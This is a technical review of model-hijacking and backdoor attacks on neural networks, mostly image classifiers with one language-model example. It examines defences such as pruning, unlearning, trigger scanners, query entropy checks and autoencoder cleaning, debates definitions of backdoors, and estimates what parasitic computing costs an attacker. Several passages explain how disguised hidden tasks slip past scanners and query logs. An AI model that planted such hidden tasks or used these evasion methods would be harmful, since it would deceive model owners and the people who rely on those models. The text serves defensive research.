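The privacy budget, $\epsilon$, measures the protection. Adding or removing one example can change the probability of any training result by a factor of at most $e^\epsilon$, apart from a small allowance. A smaller budget requires more noise.

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet18 on their poisoned set with budgets from 0.5 to 16. With the strictest budgets, accuracy on both tasks fell to about chance level or below. Both began to recover at a budget of 4 and were nearly back to normal at 8. No budget removed the hidden task while keeping the original one.

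This is expected because the method limits the influence of single examples, and a hidden task is learned from many. A budget of 0.5 limits the effect of one example to a factor of about 1.65. For 500 examples together, the exponent grows to 250 and the factor to more than $10^{108}$, which is too large to restrict anything in practice. Every picture in the poisoned distilled set also has to teach both tasks, so the noise can't disrupt one without disrupting the other. A large clean dataset with a few hundred poisoned pictures would have been a fairer test.

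#### Smaller networks

SnatchML uses no poisoned data that a defender could find. Ghorbel and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the network's excess capacity, so their first defence is to try 14 narrower versions of the network, from a tenth to three quarters of the normal width, and pick a good compromise between size and loss on the original task.

Compression cost between 0.2 and 2.6 points of accuracy on the original task, which makes it the cheapest defence in these papers, but the benefit was uneven. It worked best on ResNet-9 at a tenth of its normal width, which leaves roughly a hundredth of the weights. Identifying forty people from the emotion recogniser's scores became less accurate, falling from 23.2% to 14.4%, and telling viral from bacterial pneumonia fell from 76.4% to 54.1%, close to a coin toss. (The paper's text reports these as relative reductions of 29% and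 38% but attaches each figure to the wrong task.)

An attacker who could read the compressed network's internal features still identified the type of pneumonia correctly 75.6% of the time, down from 78.7%. In the small convolutional network, compression slightly raised the attack's accuracy on pneumonia when it used the scores. A narrower network therefore gives some protection from outsiders who see scores, but little from an owner who secretly misuses a vendor's model.

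#### Unlearning a known task

A second defence, meta-unlearning, trains the network to perform badly on the hidden task. Training alternates between a step that lowers the loss on the original task and a much smaller step that raises the loss on the hidden one. The owner has to guess in advance what the hidden task will be and needs labelled examples of it.

The table shows accuracy before and after unlearning. In the fourth column, the attacker trains a second network to do the hidden task, and in the last column, the attacker only compares scores, as SnatchML normally does.

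| Original and hidden task | Network | Original task | Hidden task, trained attacker | Hidden task, SnatchML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, identity | Small convolutional | 94% → 67% | 84% → 12% | 29% → 33% |
| Emotion, identity | ResNet-9 | 95% → 62% | 41% → 11% | 21% → 27% |
| Emotion, identity | MobileNet | 93% → 77% | 65% → 50% | 24% → 23% |
| Gender, ethnicity | Small convolutional | 87% → 65% | 51% → 15% | 29% → 27% |
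| Gender, ethnicity | ResNet-9 | 88% → 76% | 44% → 16% | 28% → 32% |
| Gender, ethnicity | MobileNet | 85% → 67% | 46% → 45% | 29% → 30% |
| Pneumonia, its type | Small convolutional | 80.3% → 62.5% | 70.0% → 37.9% | 54.3% → 62.0% |
| Pneumonia, its type | ResNet-9 | 83.0% → 84.3% | 64.8% → 65.1% | 60.2% → 63.1% |
| Pneumonia, its type | MobileNet | 79.3% → 75.3% | 66.6% → 58.7% | 65.6% → 59.5% |

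Unlearning lowered performance on the original task by up to 33 points, and SnatchML became more accurate in six of the nine cases. Unlearning harmed the trained attacker much more, but part of that improvement may not be real. When telling two types of pneumonia apart, an attacker who is right 37.9% of the time could swap the two answers and be right 62.1% of the time. Raising the loss pushes a network toward confident wrong answers, and it can be wrong that reliably only if it still holds information about the right answer.

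### Scanning the finished model

A customer who receives only the weights can run a backdoor scanner. Many scanners try to reconstruct a trigger. Neural Cleanse, a well-known example, takes each label $t$ in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to every picture:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot p),\, t\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

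Here $F$ is the network, $x_i$ is a clean picture, $p$ holds the patch's colours, and $m$ is a mask that determines how much of each pixel the patch replaces. The last term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the mask small. Suppose a street-sign classifier has a backdoor that a sticker triggers. For most labels, the search might have to replace about 80 pixels to make the network give every sign that label, but for "speed limit" it might have to replace only 12. The scanner would then report "speed limit" because its patch is unusually small.

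This method assumes that one fixed mark works on every picture and leads to one label or a few. Neither assumption holds for the hijacked photo sorter, because the Camouflager changes each photograph in its own way and the label depends on the hidden digit. Even if the scanner found a small patch for "horse", it would probably find one for each of the other nine labels too, so none would stand out.

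Salem and colleagues claim that camouflaged samples have no common feature. They contrast this with adversarial reprogramming, where every picture has the same frame and a defender who learns the frame can block it. They didn't test the claim, and it is probably too strong. The same decoder produced all the samples and left visible artifacts in them. The camouflaged 7s must also share some feature, though not necessarily one that fits into a patch, or the network could not have learned to classify them as "horse".

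Other attacks depart from the assumptions in different ways. CAMH adds the same noise to every hidden-task picture, but the scores still depend on the picture. Si and colleagues' translator has no mark in its inputs at all. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's face counter, on the other hand, might be easy to catch. One pixel switches on its hidden task, and about 98% of photographs show none of the four chosen people, so changing that pixel should push most photographs to the same output. (Their method does allow the attacker to add another loss term that trains the network to evade a particular scanner.)

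#### Running the network backwards

Amit and colleagues point out that existing scanners run a network only forwards, so they overlook anything it does in reverse. Their own detector transposes the network and searches for an input that makes it draw a picture. It starts from a random input $e$ and repeatedly adjusts it:

$$e \leftarrow e - \alpha\, \nabla_e \big\|f'(e) - \bar{x}\big\|_2^2$$

Here $f'$ is the backward network, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\bar{x}$ is the average of the owner's pictures. A network that has memorised pictures can come close to that average, while an ordinary network run backwards mostly can't. For the CIFAR-10 transformer, the remaining error was 0.226 in the ordinary version and 0.002 in the one with stored pictures. (The paper's text tells the defender to flag scores above a threshold, but its own results show that infected networks score lower.)

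The detector always ranked infected networks as more suspicious than clean ones for four of the five designs, and did so about 95% of the time for the fifth. These results may overstate its reliability. Amit and colleagues ran 20 trials on each version, and several clean versions scored almost the same in every trial, which suggests that the trials repeated the search on the same few networks. The detector also relies on the network having stored many pictures, and the defender needs software that can transpose any design.

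A defender can test a transposed network for a hidden task because there is only one way to transpose it. TrojanNet's secret order could be any of an enormous number of permutations, so a defender can't try them all.

#### Damaging what you cannot find

An owner who suspects a hidden task can also try to remove it by altering the weights slightly, in the hope that the original task survives. Amit and colleagues hid 1,024 photographs in a transformer in several ways and then added random noise to its weights. Noise on the order of $10^{-8}$ destroyed data hidden in the last bits of the weights without changing classification accuracy, but it barely affected photographs stored by the transpose attack. At $10^{-3}$ those photographs were clearly worse but still recognisable, and noise strong enough to remove them severely damaged the classifier.

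Further training on the original task removed the stored pictures only from convolutional networks. Penalising large weights during training worked only for handwritten digits. In the other cases, a penalty strong enough to prevent memorisation also harmed the original task.

Salem and colleagues did not test further training on clean photographs, the obvious remedy for an owner who has some. Results in *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning* hint that it might work, since later honest updates may have erased the hidden task from the poisoned models. But the paper does not show how well those models performed the hidden task before the updates.

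### Watching the queries

A model host that can't inspect the data or the weights still sees what users send and what the model returns. It could start by checking how certain the model is. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities $p_j$ over the labels:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

The entropy of the network's output is zero when one label gets all the probability, and two bits when four labels get a quarter each. Salem and colleagues considered rejecting queries with unusual entropy, but the values for camouflaged samples and ordinary photographs overlapped so much that any threshold would have rejected many honest users' queries. This overlap is to be expected, because training made the network assign the label "horse" with high confidence to both a horse and a camouflaged 7. The host would also need examples of both camouflaged samples and ordinary photographs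 to choose a threshold.

STRIP, a defence against backdoors, blends each incoming picture with several others and uses entropy to measure how much the predictions vary. A sticker that forces the label "speed limit" usually still works after blending, so the predictions stay the same and their entropy is low. For an ordinary picture, the predictions change. Shi and colleagues found that their poisoned pictures behaved like ordinary ones in this test. They explain that blending destroys the fine patterns that carry the hidden task.

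#### Cleaning the pictures

If the hidden signal is fragile, a host can destroy it. Salem and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, on clean photographs, then passed every query through it before the query reached the hijacked model. The attack success rate dropped to 11.1% for digits and 18.4% for portraits, which is close to guessing.

Rebuilding the query images lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 37.2 points in the model with hidden digits and 41.6 points in the one with hidden portraits, to about 52% and 44%. Neither model had seen rebuilt pictures during training, and a network trained on them might lose much less accuracy. Salem and colleagues suggest cleaning the training images as well, but they only report results for cleaning the queries.

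A host could also use the autoencoder just to detect the attack. It would run each query twice, once as it arrived and once cleaned, and return the first answer, so ordinary users would lose no accuracy. Salem and colleagues' figures limit how often the two answers would differ:

| Hidden task | Answers that change for ordinary photographs | Answers that change for disguised inputs |
|---|---|---|
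| Digits | 37% to 59% | At least 88% |
| Portraits | 42% to 70% | At least 55% |

In the first row, the model classified 99% of disguised digits correctly before cleaning and 11.1% after, so at least 87.9% of its answers must have changed. A single changed answer would mean little, but if a user sent 50 disguised digits, about 44 or more of the answers would change, compared with at most about 29 for 50 ordinary photographs. For portraits the ranges overlap, so the published figures don't show whether the test would work. An attacker could also mix in ordinary photographs or spread the queries over many accounts. The second classifier from the training-data check could serve the same purpose, because it would disagree with the hijacked model about most disguised digits.

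#### Queries for stored data

Memory backdoors are easier to notice because they make a classifier return something other than a classification. Luzon and colleagues propose measuring the normal entropy of input pictures and of raw scores, then flagging outliers. Input entropy identified the large coloured marks with near-perfect accuracy. It missed addresses hidden in the top row of an ordinary photograph, but the check on raw scores detected these, since a hundred brightness values look nothing like a hundred label scores. Luzon and colleagues warn that more covert versions might avoid both checks.

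For language models, they recommend removing random-looking strings from prompts, because their own attack uses an eight-character code as the address. They don't report testing this defense. It might inconvenience programmers, who paste such strings into prompts for ordinary reasons. An attacker could also use a sequence of common words as the address instead.

#### What a log can reveal

Some attacks show up only when a host compares queries. An attacker who learns an adversarial program by trial and error sends a long series of very similar inputs. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* proposes storing each user's queries and blocking accounts whose queries are too similar. The defence still worked, but less well, when the attacker first prepared the program on a substitute model. The cloaks from the federated attack should leave a similar trace, because the attacker submits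 every picture nine or ten times.

The photographs that hide the digits may also recur in the log, as they do in the training data, but an attacker could presumably use a new photograph for each query.

Two of the attacks leave the input unchanged. If someone uses an emotion recogniser to identify people, its log contains ordinary photographs of faces, and a hijacked translator's log contains ordinary film reviews. The translator's answers might still look odd compared with another translator's. The emotion recogniser gives the same answers it would give an honest user, so its log would not reveal the attack.

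## Whether a hidden task is a backdoor

Researchers have mostly tested hijacked models with defences designed for backdoors. The papers disagree on whether a hidden task is a backdoor, and the answer partly determines whether these tests make sense.

### Competing classifications

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov count hidden tasks as backdoors. They first describe a backdoor in the usual way, as a covert function that makes a model give incorrect outputs when the input contains a trigger. Their formal definition is wider and covers any model that supports a second, adversarial task on inputs with a certain feature. The second task can be trivial, such as giving the label "hen" to every picture that contains the trigger, which they trained several object classifiers to do. It can also be as complex as recognising the people in a photograph.

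Salem and colleagues instead treat a backdoor as a special case of model hijacking, in which the attacker's task is to give one chosen label to every input with the trigger. *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning* accepts this only "to some extent" and adds that an entirely different task is harder to achieve.

Both positions describe a range of attacks that runs from a single fixed label to a complete second task, and they differ mainly in terminology. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the whole range backdoors, while Salem and colleagues call it hijacking and use "backdoor" only for the simplest attacks.

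However, an ordinary backdoor doesn't meet all of Salem and colleagues' own requirements for hijacking. The fourth is that the model gives more or less random answers to undisguised inputs for the hidden task. A backdoored model has to answer "stop" when a stop sign lacks the trigger sticker, or its owner would soon notice a problem. A backdoor is therefore hijacking only in the loose sense that the attacker has made the model do something extra.

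Shi and colleagues distinguish their distilled datasets from "typical backdoor attacks" because their method needs no trigger and doesn't aim to cause misclassification. The second reason is weak. If a photograph of a frog hides a 7 and the model answers "horse", the label the attacker assigned to 7, the model has still misclassified the frog. Similarly, a backdoored model that labels a stop sign with a sticker "speed limit" is wrong about the sign, but gives the answer the attacker trained it to give. The first reason depends on whether a disguise counts as a trigger.

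The review by Gao and colleagues lists TrojanNet, the network that performs a secret task when someone rearranges its weights, among attacks on deployed models. They call it "a different backdoor strategy" because its two tasks belong to different applications, such as traffic signs and faces. In all other backdoor attacks, they write, both tasks belong to the same application. Later, though, they describe the hijacked face counter as a backdoor with a task totally different from its main one. Their formal definition covers neither network, since it requires every input with the trigger to get the same label, whatever else the input shows.

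Guo and colleagues present TrojanNet as steganography, with one network as the secret message and another as its carrier. Luzon and colleagues call their method for extracting training images a backdoor because an address in the query triggers it. They say it differs from earlier backdoors in producing images instead of labels and in needing a separate trigger for each piece of stored data.

### The formal definition

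Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's definition starts with a main task $m: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$, which assigns a label from the set $\mathcal{Y}$ to each input in the set $\mathcal{X}$. A model $\theta^*$ for this task is backdoored if it also supports an adversarial task $m^*: \mathcal{X}^* \to \mathcal{Y}^*$, so that

$$\theta^*(x) = y \;\text{ for all } x \in \mathcal{X}\setminus\mathcal{X}^*, \qquad \theta^*(x^*) = y^* \;\text{ for all } x^* \in \mathcal{X}^*$$

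Here $\mathcal{X}^*$ is the set of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and $\mathcal{X}\setminus\mathcal{X}^*$ is the set of ordinary inputs. An ordinary input $x$ has the correct label $y$, and the attacker wants a triggering input $x^*$ to get the label $y^*$. The attacker's labels $\mathcal{Y}^*$ must all come from $\mathcal{Y}$, because the model has only one set of outputs.

A predicate, $Bd$, determines which inputs belong to $\mathcal{X}^*$. It is 1 if an input has the backdoor feature and 0 if it doesn't. For a sticker backdoor, $Bd$ is 1 for a picture of a sign with the sticker on it.

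The attacker makes training examples with two further functions. The first, $\mu$, turns an ordinary input into a triggering one. The second, $\nu$, takes the ordinary input and its correct label and returns the attacker's label. In the "hen" attack, $\mu$ might change one pixel, and $\nu$ always returns "hen". In the network that reads two-digit numbers, $\mu$ adds a small pattern in the corner, and one version of $\nu$ adds the digits.

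Taken literally, the definition requires a correct answer for every input, which no realistic network achieves. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov evidently mean reasonable accuracy, since they include the face counter, which often misidentified people.

In what Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call a semantic backdoor, some ordinary inputs already contain the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to add it. They trained a film-review classifier to rate any review that mentions Ed Wood, a director famous for bad films, as positive. It rated 98% of such reviews positive, compared with 53% for the clean model. A reviewer who mentions Ed Wood can therefore set off the backdoor without knowing it.

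### Four test cases

The table applies the backdoor definitions from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov and from Gao and colleagues to four cases. SnatchML, a method by Ghorbel and colleagues, identifies people by comparing scores from an honestly trained model.

| Case | $Bd$ | What the model returns | Backdoor for Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov? | Backdoor for Gao and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised digit, hijacked photo sorter | 1, if the disguise is the feature | The label that stands for the digit, 99% of the time | Yes | No, because the label varies |
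| Undisguised digit, same photo sorter | 0 | The right label about 10% of the time | This input doesn't trigger one | This input doesn't trigger one |
| Ordinary picture, TrojanNet with its secret key | 0 | An answer to the secret task | No | No |
| Ordinary face, emotion recogniser read with SnatchML | 0 | The usual emotion scores | No | No |

The disguised digit fits the broader definition, but not the functions that go with it. The function $\mu$ takes one ordinary input, whereas the Camouflager takes a photograph and a digit. The attacker's label depends on the digit, so $\nu$ can't compute it from the photograph and its correct label. This reflects a difference between the attacks. The "hen" attack changes the model's output on the task its owner built it for, while a hijacker of the photo sorter makes it do a different task, classifying a digit unrelated to the photograph.

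The definition doesn't require any particular answer for the undisguised digit, because it is neither one of the owner's photographs nor a triggering input. The photo sorter is still backdoored, even though this input doesn't activate the hidden task.

No input makes TrojanNet's published network perform the secret task, because the secret key reorders the weights and doesn't change the input. TrojanNet would fit the definition only if the key counted as part of the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov still include it among "backdoored models that can switch between tasks", so they too use "backdoor" more loosely than their definition allows.

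In SnatchML, the attacker identifies a person from the usual emotion scores of an emotion recogniser, so the model never switches tasks. Ghorbel and colleagues still call this hijacking. That partly fits the account by Salem and colleagues, who count a model as hijacked when an adversary can use it after training for the adversary's own task. But they also describe hijacking as an attack during training, which SnatchML is not.

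The definition divides inputs into two sets and assumes the model performs one task on each. The hijacked translator instead performs both tasks on the same film review. It produces a usable translation, and its choice of common words also encodes whether the review is favourable.

### Whether a disguise is a trigger

The photo sorter can read disguised digits but not plain ones, so the disguise acts like a trigger for the hidden task. It also meets the formal definition of a trigger, because $Bd$ can stand for any feature that separates the attacker's inputs from the owner's.

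A disguise differs from a sticker in other ways. The attacker can put the same sticker on any sign, and the sticker contains no information about what the sign shows. The Camouflager produces a different pattern for each pair of pictures, and that pattern also encodes the digit.

The low score on plain digits has two possible explanations. The network may have learned to detect traces of the Camouflager and switch tasks when it finds them, which would make those traces a trigger. Or it may have no separate switch and have learned to read digits only in the form the Camouflager gives them, much as someone who learned Morse code by ear can't necessarily read it on paper.

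To help distinguish these explanations, the attacker could run a photograph of a frog through the Camouflager with a blank picture in place of the digit. If the photo sorter still output "frog", the Camouflager's traces alone would not be enough to switch tasks. Salem and colleagues don't report such a test.

Their naive attack, which used undisguised digits, shows that a hidden task doesn't need a disguise. The only possible trigger was the digit itself, which the network could easily distinguish from a photograph. So if Shi and colleagues' victim model classifies plain digits, they are right that it has no trigger in the everyday sense, but $Bd$ could still be 1 for every digit.

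Like TrojanNet's key, the disguise helps hide the secret task from an inspector who tests for it. Guo and colleagues explain that they didn't simply train one network on both tasks because an inspector who suspected the secret task could collect labelled examples of it and test the network on them. This test would expose the naive photo sorter, which would nearly always label plain 7s "horse". It would not expose the version trained with disguised digits unless the inspector also had the Camouflager.

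### When the definition is too broad

The number reader shows how much the word "adversarial" matters in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's definition. They imagine it reading the amounts on cheques, where a hidden mark that made it add or multiply the digits would change the amount. If a company instead sold the same network as a calculator, with a manual explaining that one mark means "add" and the other "multiply", nobody would call it a backdoor, even though the weights, marks and answers would be the same.

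Without that word, the definition would cover every model. For example, let $\mathcal{X}^*$ be all X-ray images. Even before anyone tampered with it, the photo sorter gave each X-ray some label, so one can define the second task as giving exactly those labels. The model performs this task perfectly, although nobody chose the task or has any use for it.

Even a useful second task may be one that nobody planted. In adversarial reprogramming, the attacker surrounds each picture with a frame of pixels. The framed picture is a marked input, and a classifier that nobody has tampered with usually gives it the label the attacker wants. If the definition applied here, a network could become backdoored when a stranger found the right frame, even though nobody had changed its weights. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov avoid this conclusion by classing reprogramming as an adversarial example, an attack that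 changes only the input. Gao and colleagues discuss a similar case, a patch that makes an untampered model misclassify almost any picture, and call it a "ghost" backdoor.

Intent to harm can't be the deciding factor either, because backdoors have honest uses. Gao and colleagues describe model owners who plant them as watermarks so they can later prove that a copied model is theirs. Luzon and colleagues suggest that people could plant a memory backdoor in their own data to show that someone had trained on it without permission. In both cases, the person who plants the backdoor keeps it secret from whoever might misuse the model or the data.

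Secrecy seems to matter more than malice, but it can apply to different things. Luzon and colleagues write the backdoor attacker's aim as

$$\min\; R_s + \lambda_1 R_b + \lambda_2 R_p$$

where $R_s$ is the error on ordinary inputs, $R_b$ is the error on triggering inputs, and $R_p$ is the risk that a detector notices the poisoned examples. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ determine how much the last two matter. An attacker whose target is an automated training service that doesn't check for triggers can set $\lambda_2$ to zero and use conspicuous examples. The attacker still has to hide the existence of the backdoor from the customer.

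A better definition would require that someone deliberately planted the behaviour, that they hid it from people who rely on the model, and that certain inputs activate it. It would include the hijacked photo sorter and the face counter, and exclude the documented calculator, adversarial reprogramming and SnatchML. TrojanNet would meet the first two conditions but not the third.

### When the definition is too narrow

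Under Gao and colleagues' formal definition, a trigger always leads to the same label, which excludes attacks that are almost identical to ordinary backdoors. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used the same method and a one-pixel trigger for both a "hen" backdoor and the face counter. The "hen" version cut accuracy on ordinary pictures from 69.1% to 68.9% and gave the label "hen" to 99% of pictures with the trigger. The face counter mainly needed a different $\nu$, the function that chooses the attacker's labels. It would be odd to call the face counter a different kind of attack because of that change, when the attacker gains access in the same way and the owner is equally unaware.

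The boundary isn't sharp in practice either. Gao and colleagues' review includes class-specific backdoors, in which the trigger's effect depends on what the picture shows. The original *BadNets* paper by Gu and colleagues describes a digit classifier that outputs the next digit up when the trigger is present, so a 3 becomes a 4. The network has to recognise the digit to do this. Adding two digits is a small step further, and the photo sorter's hidden task is only somewhat further than that.

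### What depends on the answer

#### Choosing a defence

An owner who decides that a hidden task is a backdoor may trust a clean result from a standard backdoor scanner, which would be risky with the photo sorter because its disguise differs from picture to picture. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also point out that scanners such as Neural Cleanse can't find semantic backdoors.

The attacker's means of access is a better guide to defence than the name of the attack. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose detecting tampered training code by checking the computational graph, a record of the steps that lead from the inputs to the loss. An expert checks and signs the correct graph, and the owner compares it with the actual graph at every training step. The attacker's extra loss requires running the model an extra time, which changes the graph whether the planted task is labelling everything "hen" or recognising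 faces. The check assumes that the attacker can alter only the code that computes the loss. It would miss the disguised digits, because they arrive as ordinary training data and leave the graph unchanged.

Gao and colleagues organise their review along these lines, with six points of entry: training code, outsourced training, pretrained models, data collection, collaborative learning and deployed models. They list inspecting the training data as a possible defence only for data collection, because in the other cases the defender usually doesn't see the poisoned examples. A hidden task planted by any of these routes fits this scheme, whether or not it is called a backdoor.

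#### Measuring success

Calling a hidden task a backdoor can also lead people to use the wrong measure, the share of triggering inputs that get one chosen label. If the chosen label were "horse", which stands for 7, the photo sorter would score about 10% on a test with equal numbers of each disguised digit, because only a tenth of them are 7s. People could conclude from this score that the backdoor had failed, even if the sorter did the hidden task almost perfectly.

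#### Official taxonomies

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI groups them by the attacker's goal. For predictive systems, such as image classifiers, it lists three goals: availability breakdown (disrupting the service), integrity violation (making the system produce outputs that serve the attacker instead of its intended purpose) and privacy compromise (extracting restricted information, such as training data). For generative systems, it adds misuse enablement (getting around the owner's limits on use). It classes backdoor poisoning as an integrity violation.

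Hidden tasks don't all belong in the same group. The disguised digits probably come under integrity, because the attacker poisons the data to get outputs of their choosing. A memory backdoor can enter through the same tampered code as the "hen" backdoor, but the attacker uses it to extract training data, so it belongs under privacy. The face counter is harder to place, because it reveals who is in a new photograph, not what was in the training set.

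Parasitic computing fits these categories worst. The attacker wants free use of the model and has no reason to disrupt the service or learn about the training data. Misuse enablement comes closest, but it is a category for generative systems, so it might cover the hijacked translator but not the photo sorter. The photo sorter would remain under integrity. An owner checking integrity would naturally look for wrong answers, but on ordinary photographs the hijacked sorter gives about as many as a clean model does.

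## Whether free computation repays the attacker

Salem and colleagues argue that an attacker could hijack a free public model to avoid the cost of running one. But their attacker has to disguise every query, which also takes computation. If the attacker only wants to save money, the attack makes sense if disguising a picture takes less computation than classifying it.

### The first parasitic computer

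The term "parasitic computing" comes from an experiment that Vincent Freeh and three colleagues at the University of Notre Dame published in 2001. It used a routine check on internet messages, which Freeh describes in *Computing with the TCP checksum*. The sender adds up a message's contents and includes a number based on the total, called a checksum. The receiving computer repeats the sum and discards the message if the two don't match, because it was probably damaged on the way.

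Suppose the sender wants to know whether 3 + 5 equals 8. They put 3 and 5 in a message to a web server, with the checksum that would be correct for 8. The server adds 3 and 5, finds that the total matches, and passes the message to its web software, which returns an error because the message isn't a proper request for a page. The sender takes any reply as a yes. If the sender had asked about 9, the server would have discarded the message without replying. Freeh and his colleagues used servers in North America, Europe and Asia in this way to test solutions to a logic problem, without their owners' knowledge.

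Freeh puts the method's overhead at several hundred times its benefit, since the sender has to build and transmit a whole message to get a few numbers added and compared. Classifying a picture takes much more arithmetic than computing a checksum, so a hijacked model could in principle do more useful work for the attacker relative to the overhead.

### What hosting costs now

Salem and colleagues cited prices of $0.11 to $2.44 an hour in 2021, or about $80 to $1,780 for a month of continuous use. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform pricing* lists a small two-processor machine for running models at $0.057 an hour, about $42 a month. Another two-processor machine costs $0.1095, almost exactly the lowest price in the 2021 range. (Google's prices depend on the region, so this comparison with the earlier European prices is rough.)

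Other hosts charge similar prices or less. Hugging Face's *Machine Learning At Your Service* advertises dedicated hosting from $0.06 an hour. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, customers with a paid plan can also run a program on a basic two-processor machine at no hourly charge.

The claimed saving is most plausible for someone who needs a few answers at unpredictable times. An earlier version of Google Cloud's *Vertex AI pricing* listed an automatically built image classifier at $1.375 for every hour it was online, even if nobody used it, so keeping one available all month cost about $1,000.

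Someone who can wait for the answers pays much less. Hugging Face charges $0.01 an hour for a batch job on a two-processor machine, and only while the job is starting or running. If a small classifier handled ten pictures a second, it would classify a million in about 28 hours, for about 28 cents.

### The cost of disguising a digit

The Camouflager, the network that blends a digit into a photograph, has to run before every query. Salem and colleagues don't give its total size, but they publish its layer sizes. Each layer applies filters four pixels high and four wide to a stack of images called channels, so the layer has 4 × 4 × the channels going in × the channels coming out weights. The following figures are calculated from those sizes, assuming colour pictures with three channels and ignoring biases and normalisation.

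| Layer | Each encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 × 4 × 3 × 12 = 576 | 4 × 4 × 192 × 96 = 294,912 |
| Second | 4 × 4 × 12 × 24 = 4,608 | 4 × 4 × 96 × 48 = 73,728 |
| Third | 4 × 4 × 24 × 48 = 18,432 | 4 × 4 × 48 × 24 = 18,432 |
| Fourth | 4 × 4 × 48 × 96 = 73,728 | 4 × 4 × 24 × 3 = 1,152 |
| Total | 97,344 | 388,224 |

The decoder starts with 192 channels because it receives 96 from each encoder. Two encoders and a decoder have 582,912 weights in all.

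LeNet-5, a digit classifier from 1998, has about 60,000 weights and reads about 99% of MNIST digits correctly. The hijacked photo sorter also gets 99%, but the attacker has to run a network nearly ten times the size of LeNet-5 just to disguise each digit.

The number of weights is only a rough guide to how much computation is needed, because these layers use each weight at many positions in the picture. Salem and colleagues don't state how far the filters move at each step, so the rough multiplication counts below assume a common design in which each encoder layer halves the picture's height and width and each decoder layer doubles them.

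| Network | Picture size | Weights | Multiplications per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 32 × 32 | 0.06 million | 0.3 million |
| Camouflager | 224 × 224 | 0.58 million | 290 million |
| ResNet18, the photo sorter | 224 × 224 | 11 million | 1,800 million |

Salem and colleagues enlarged their pictures to 224 by 224 pixels. With pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, the Camouflager would need about 6 million multiplications, still almost twenty times as many as LeNet-5.

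The attacker's saving depends on how much computation the most efficient alternative would need, however much work the owner's computer does. The photo sorter does about six times as much arithmetic as the Camouflager, at the owner's expense, but most of it is worthless to an attacker who could get the same answer with 0.3 million multiplications.

An attacker could reduce the computation slightly by hiding every digit in the same photograph, encoding that photograph once and storing the result. Each query would still require running 485,568 weights, about eight times LeNet-5's total. The repeated photograph would also make the queries easier to spot.

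Preparation also takes more work. Salem and colleagues list the resources needed to train the Camouflager among their attack's limitations, and suggest adapting an already trained network to reduce them. The attacker needs thousands of labelled digits to poison the training set, and could have trained LeNet-5 on those digits directly. The attacker may also have to write the software, because Salem announced only that the code would be released soon in the attack's repository, *Model Hijacking*. Zhao and colleagues have published code for their own attack.

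### Larger hidden tasks

The calculation changes if the hidden task is harder. Let $F$ be the extra cost of preparing the attack compared with preparing one's own model. Let $m$ be the cost of classifying one picture with one's own model, and $d$ the cost of disguising a picture and sending it to the hijacked one. If $m$ is greater than $d$, the attack pays for itself once the number of pictures, $n$, satisfies

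$$n > \frac{F}{m-d}$$

For example, suppose the attack costs an extra $200 to prepare, running one's own model costs $1 per thousand pictures, and disguising and sending the pictures costs $0.20 per thousand. The attacker saves $0.80 per thousand and breaks even after 250,000 pictures. With digits, $d$ is greater than $m$, so the attacker loses money on every query.

The Camouflager doesn't need more layers when the hidden task would otherwise require a bigger classifier. Running its 0.58 million weights would cost little compared with running a classifier of 100 million. An attacker might run the Camouflager on a basic machine and avoid renting a graphics processor, which Hugging Face offers from $0.40 an hour, or about $290 a month.

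Reusing one Camouflager on several models, as Salem and colleagues did, also spreads the preparation cost, which reduces $F$ for each model but leaves $d$ unchanged.

However, the hijacked network limits how large the hidden task can be. If a task needs 100 million weights, a ResNet18, which has 11 million, can't do it well, so the attacker would have to find a free service that runs a much larger network. For the tasks that Salem and colleagues hid in a ResNet18, the attacker already has a good alternative in MobileNetV2, the image classifier they used to train the Camouflager. It has about 3.4 million weights and needs about 300 million multiplications per picture, roughly as many as the Camouflager under the assumption above. A version adapted to classify portraits would therefore need about as much computation per picture as disguising them, and the hijacked model got only 73.7% of portraits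 right.

In *Vera Verto*, one of the later attacks, the attacker has to run BERT, a language model, on each restaurant review before hiding it in a picture. BERT's smaller original version has about 110 million weights, roughly ten times as many as a ResNet18, and the attacker has already trained it to rate the reviews. It would take less work to read the rating from BERT and skip the hijacked model.

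Si and colleagues' hijacked translator is the strongest example of free computation repaying the attacker, who submits a film review unchanged and only has to count common words in the translation. But it was about ten percentage points less accurate on short reviews than an ordinary classifier. The attack by He and colleagues also takes little computation to use, since the attacker adds a fixed noise pattern and runs one small extra layer. But the attacker pays to train the owner's whole model, which could easily cost more than the attack saves on hosting.

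All these savings depend on the service staying free and accepting enough queries, which the attacker can't control. The owner might start charging, limit each user's queries, or replace the model with one trained on clean data, and the attacker would have to start again.

Zhao and colleagues describe their attacker as free-riding at the victim's expense. How much the victim loses depends on how they pay for hosting. A victim who rents a machine by the hour pays nothing extra for a few more queries, unless the extra traffic forces them to rent another machine.

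### Motives other than saving money

An attacker may care more about secrecy than about the hosting bill. Someone who runs an illegal classifier on a rented machine leaves a copy of it with the hosting company, along with payment records. A hijacked photo sorter's log contains only what look like ordinary photographs. An attacker might also want somebody else to take the blame.

For private use, though, running a small classifier on one's own laptop is more secret than hijacking, because a hijacker has to send every picture to a stranger who may keep it. The hijacker also still has incriminating software, because the Camouflager and the label mapping together reveal the hidden task. Hijacking hides more when the attacker wants to offer the illegal service to other people without hosting it.

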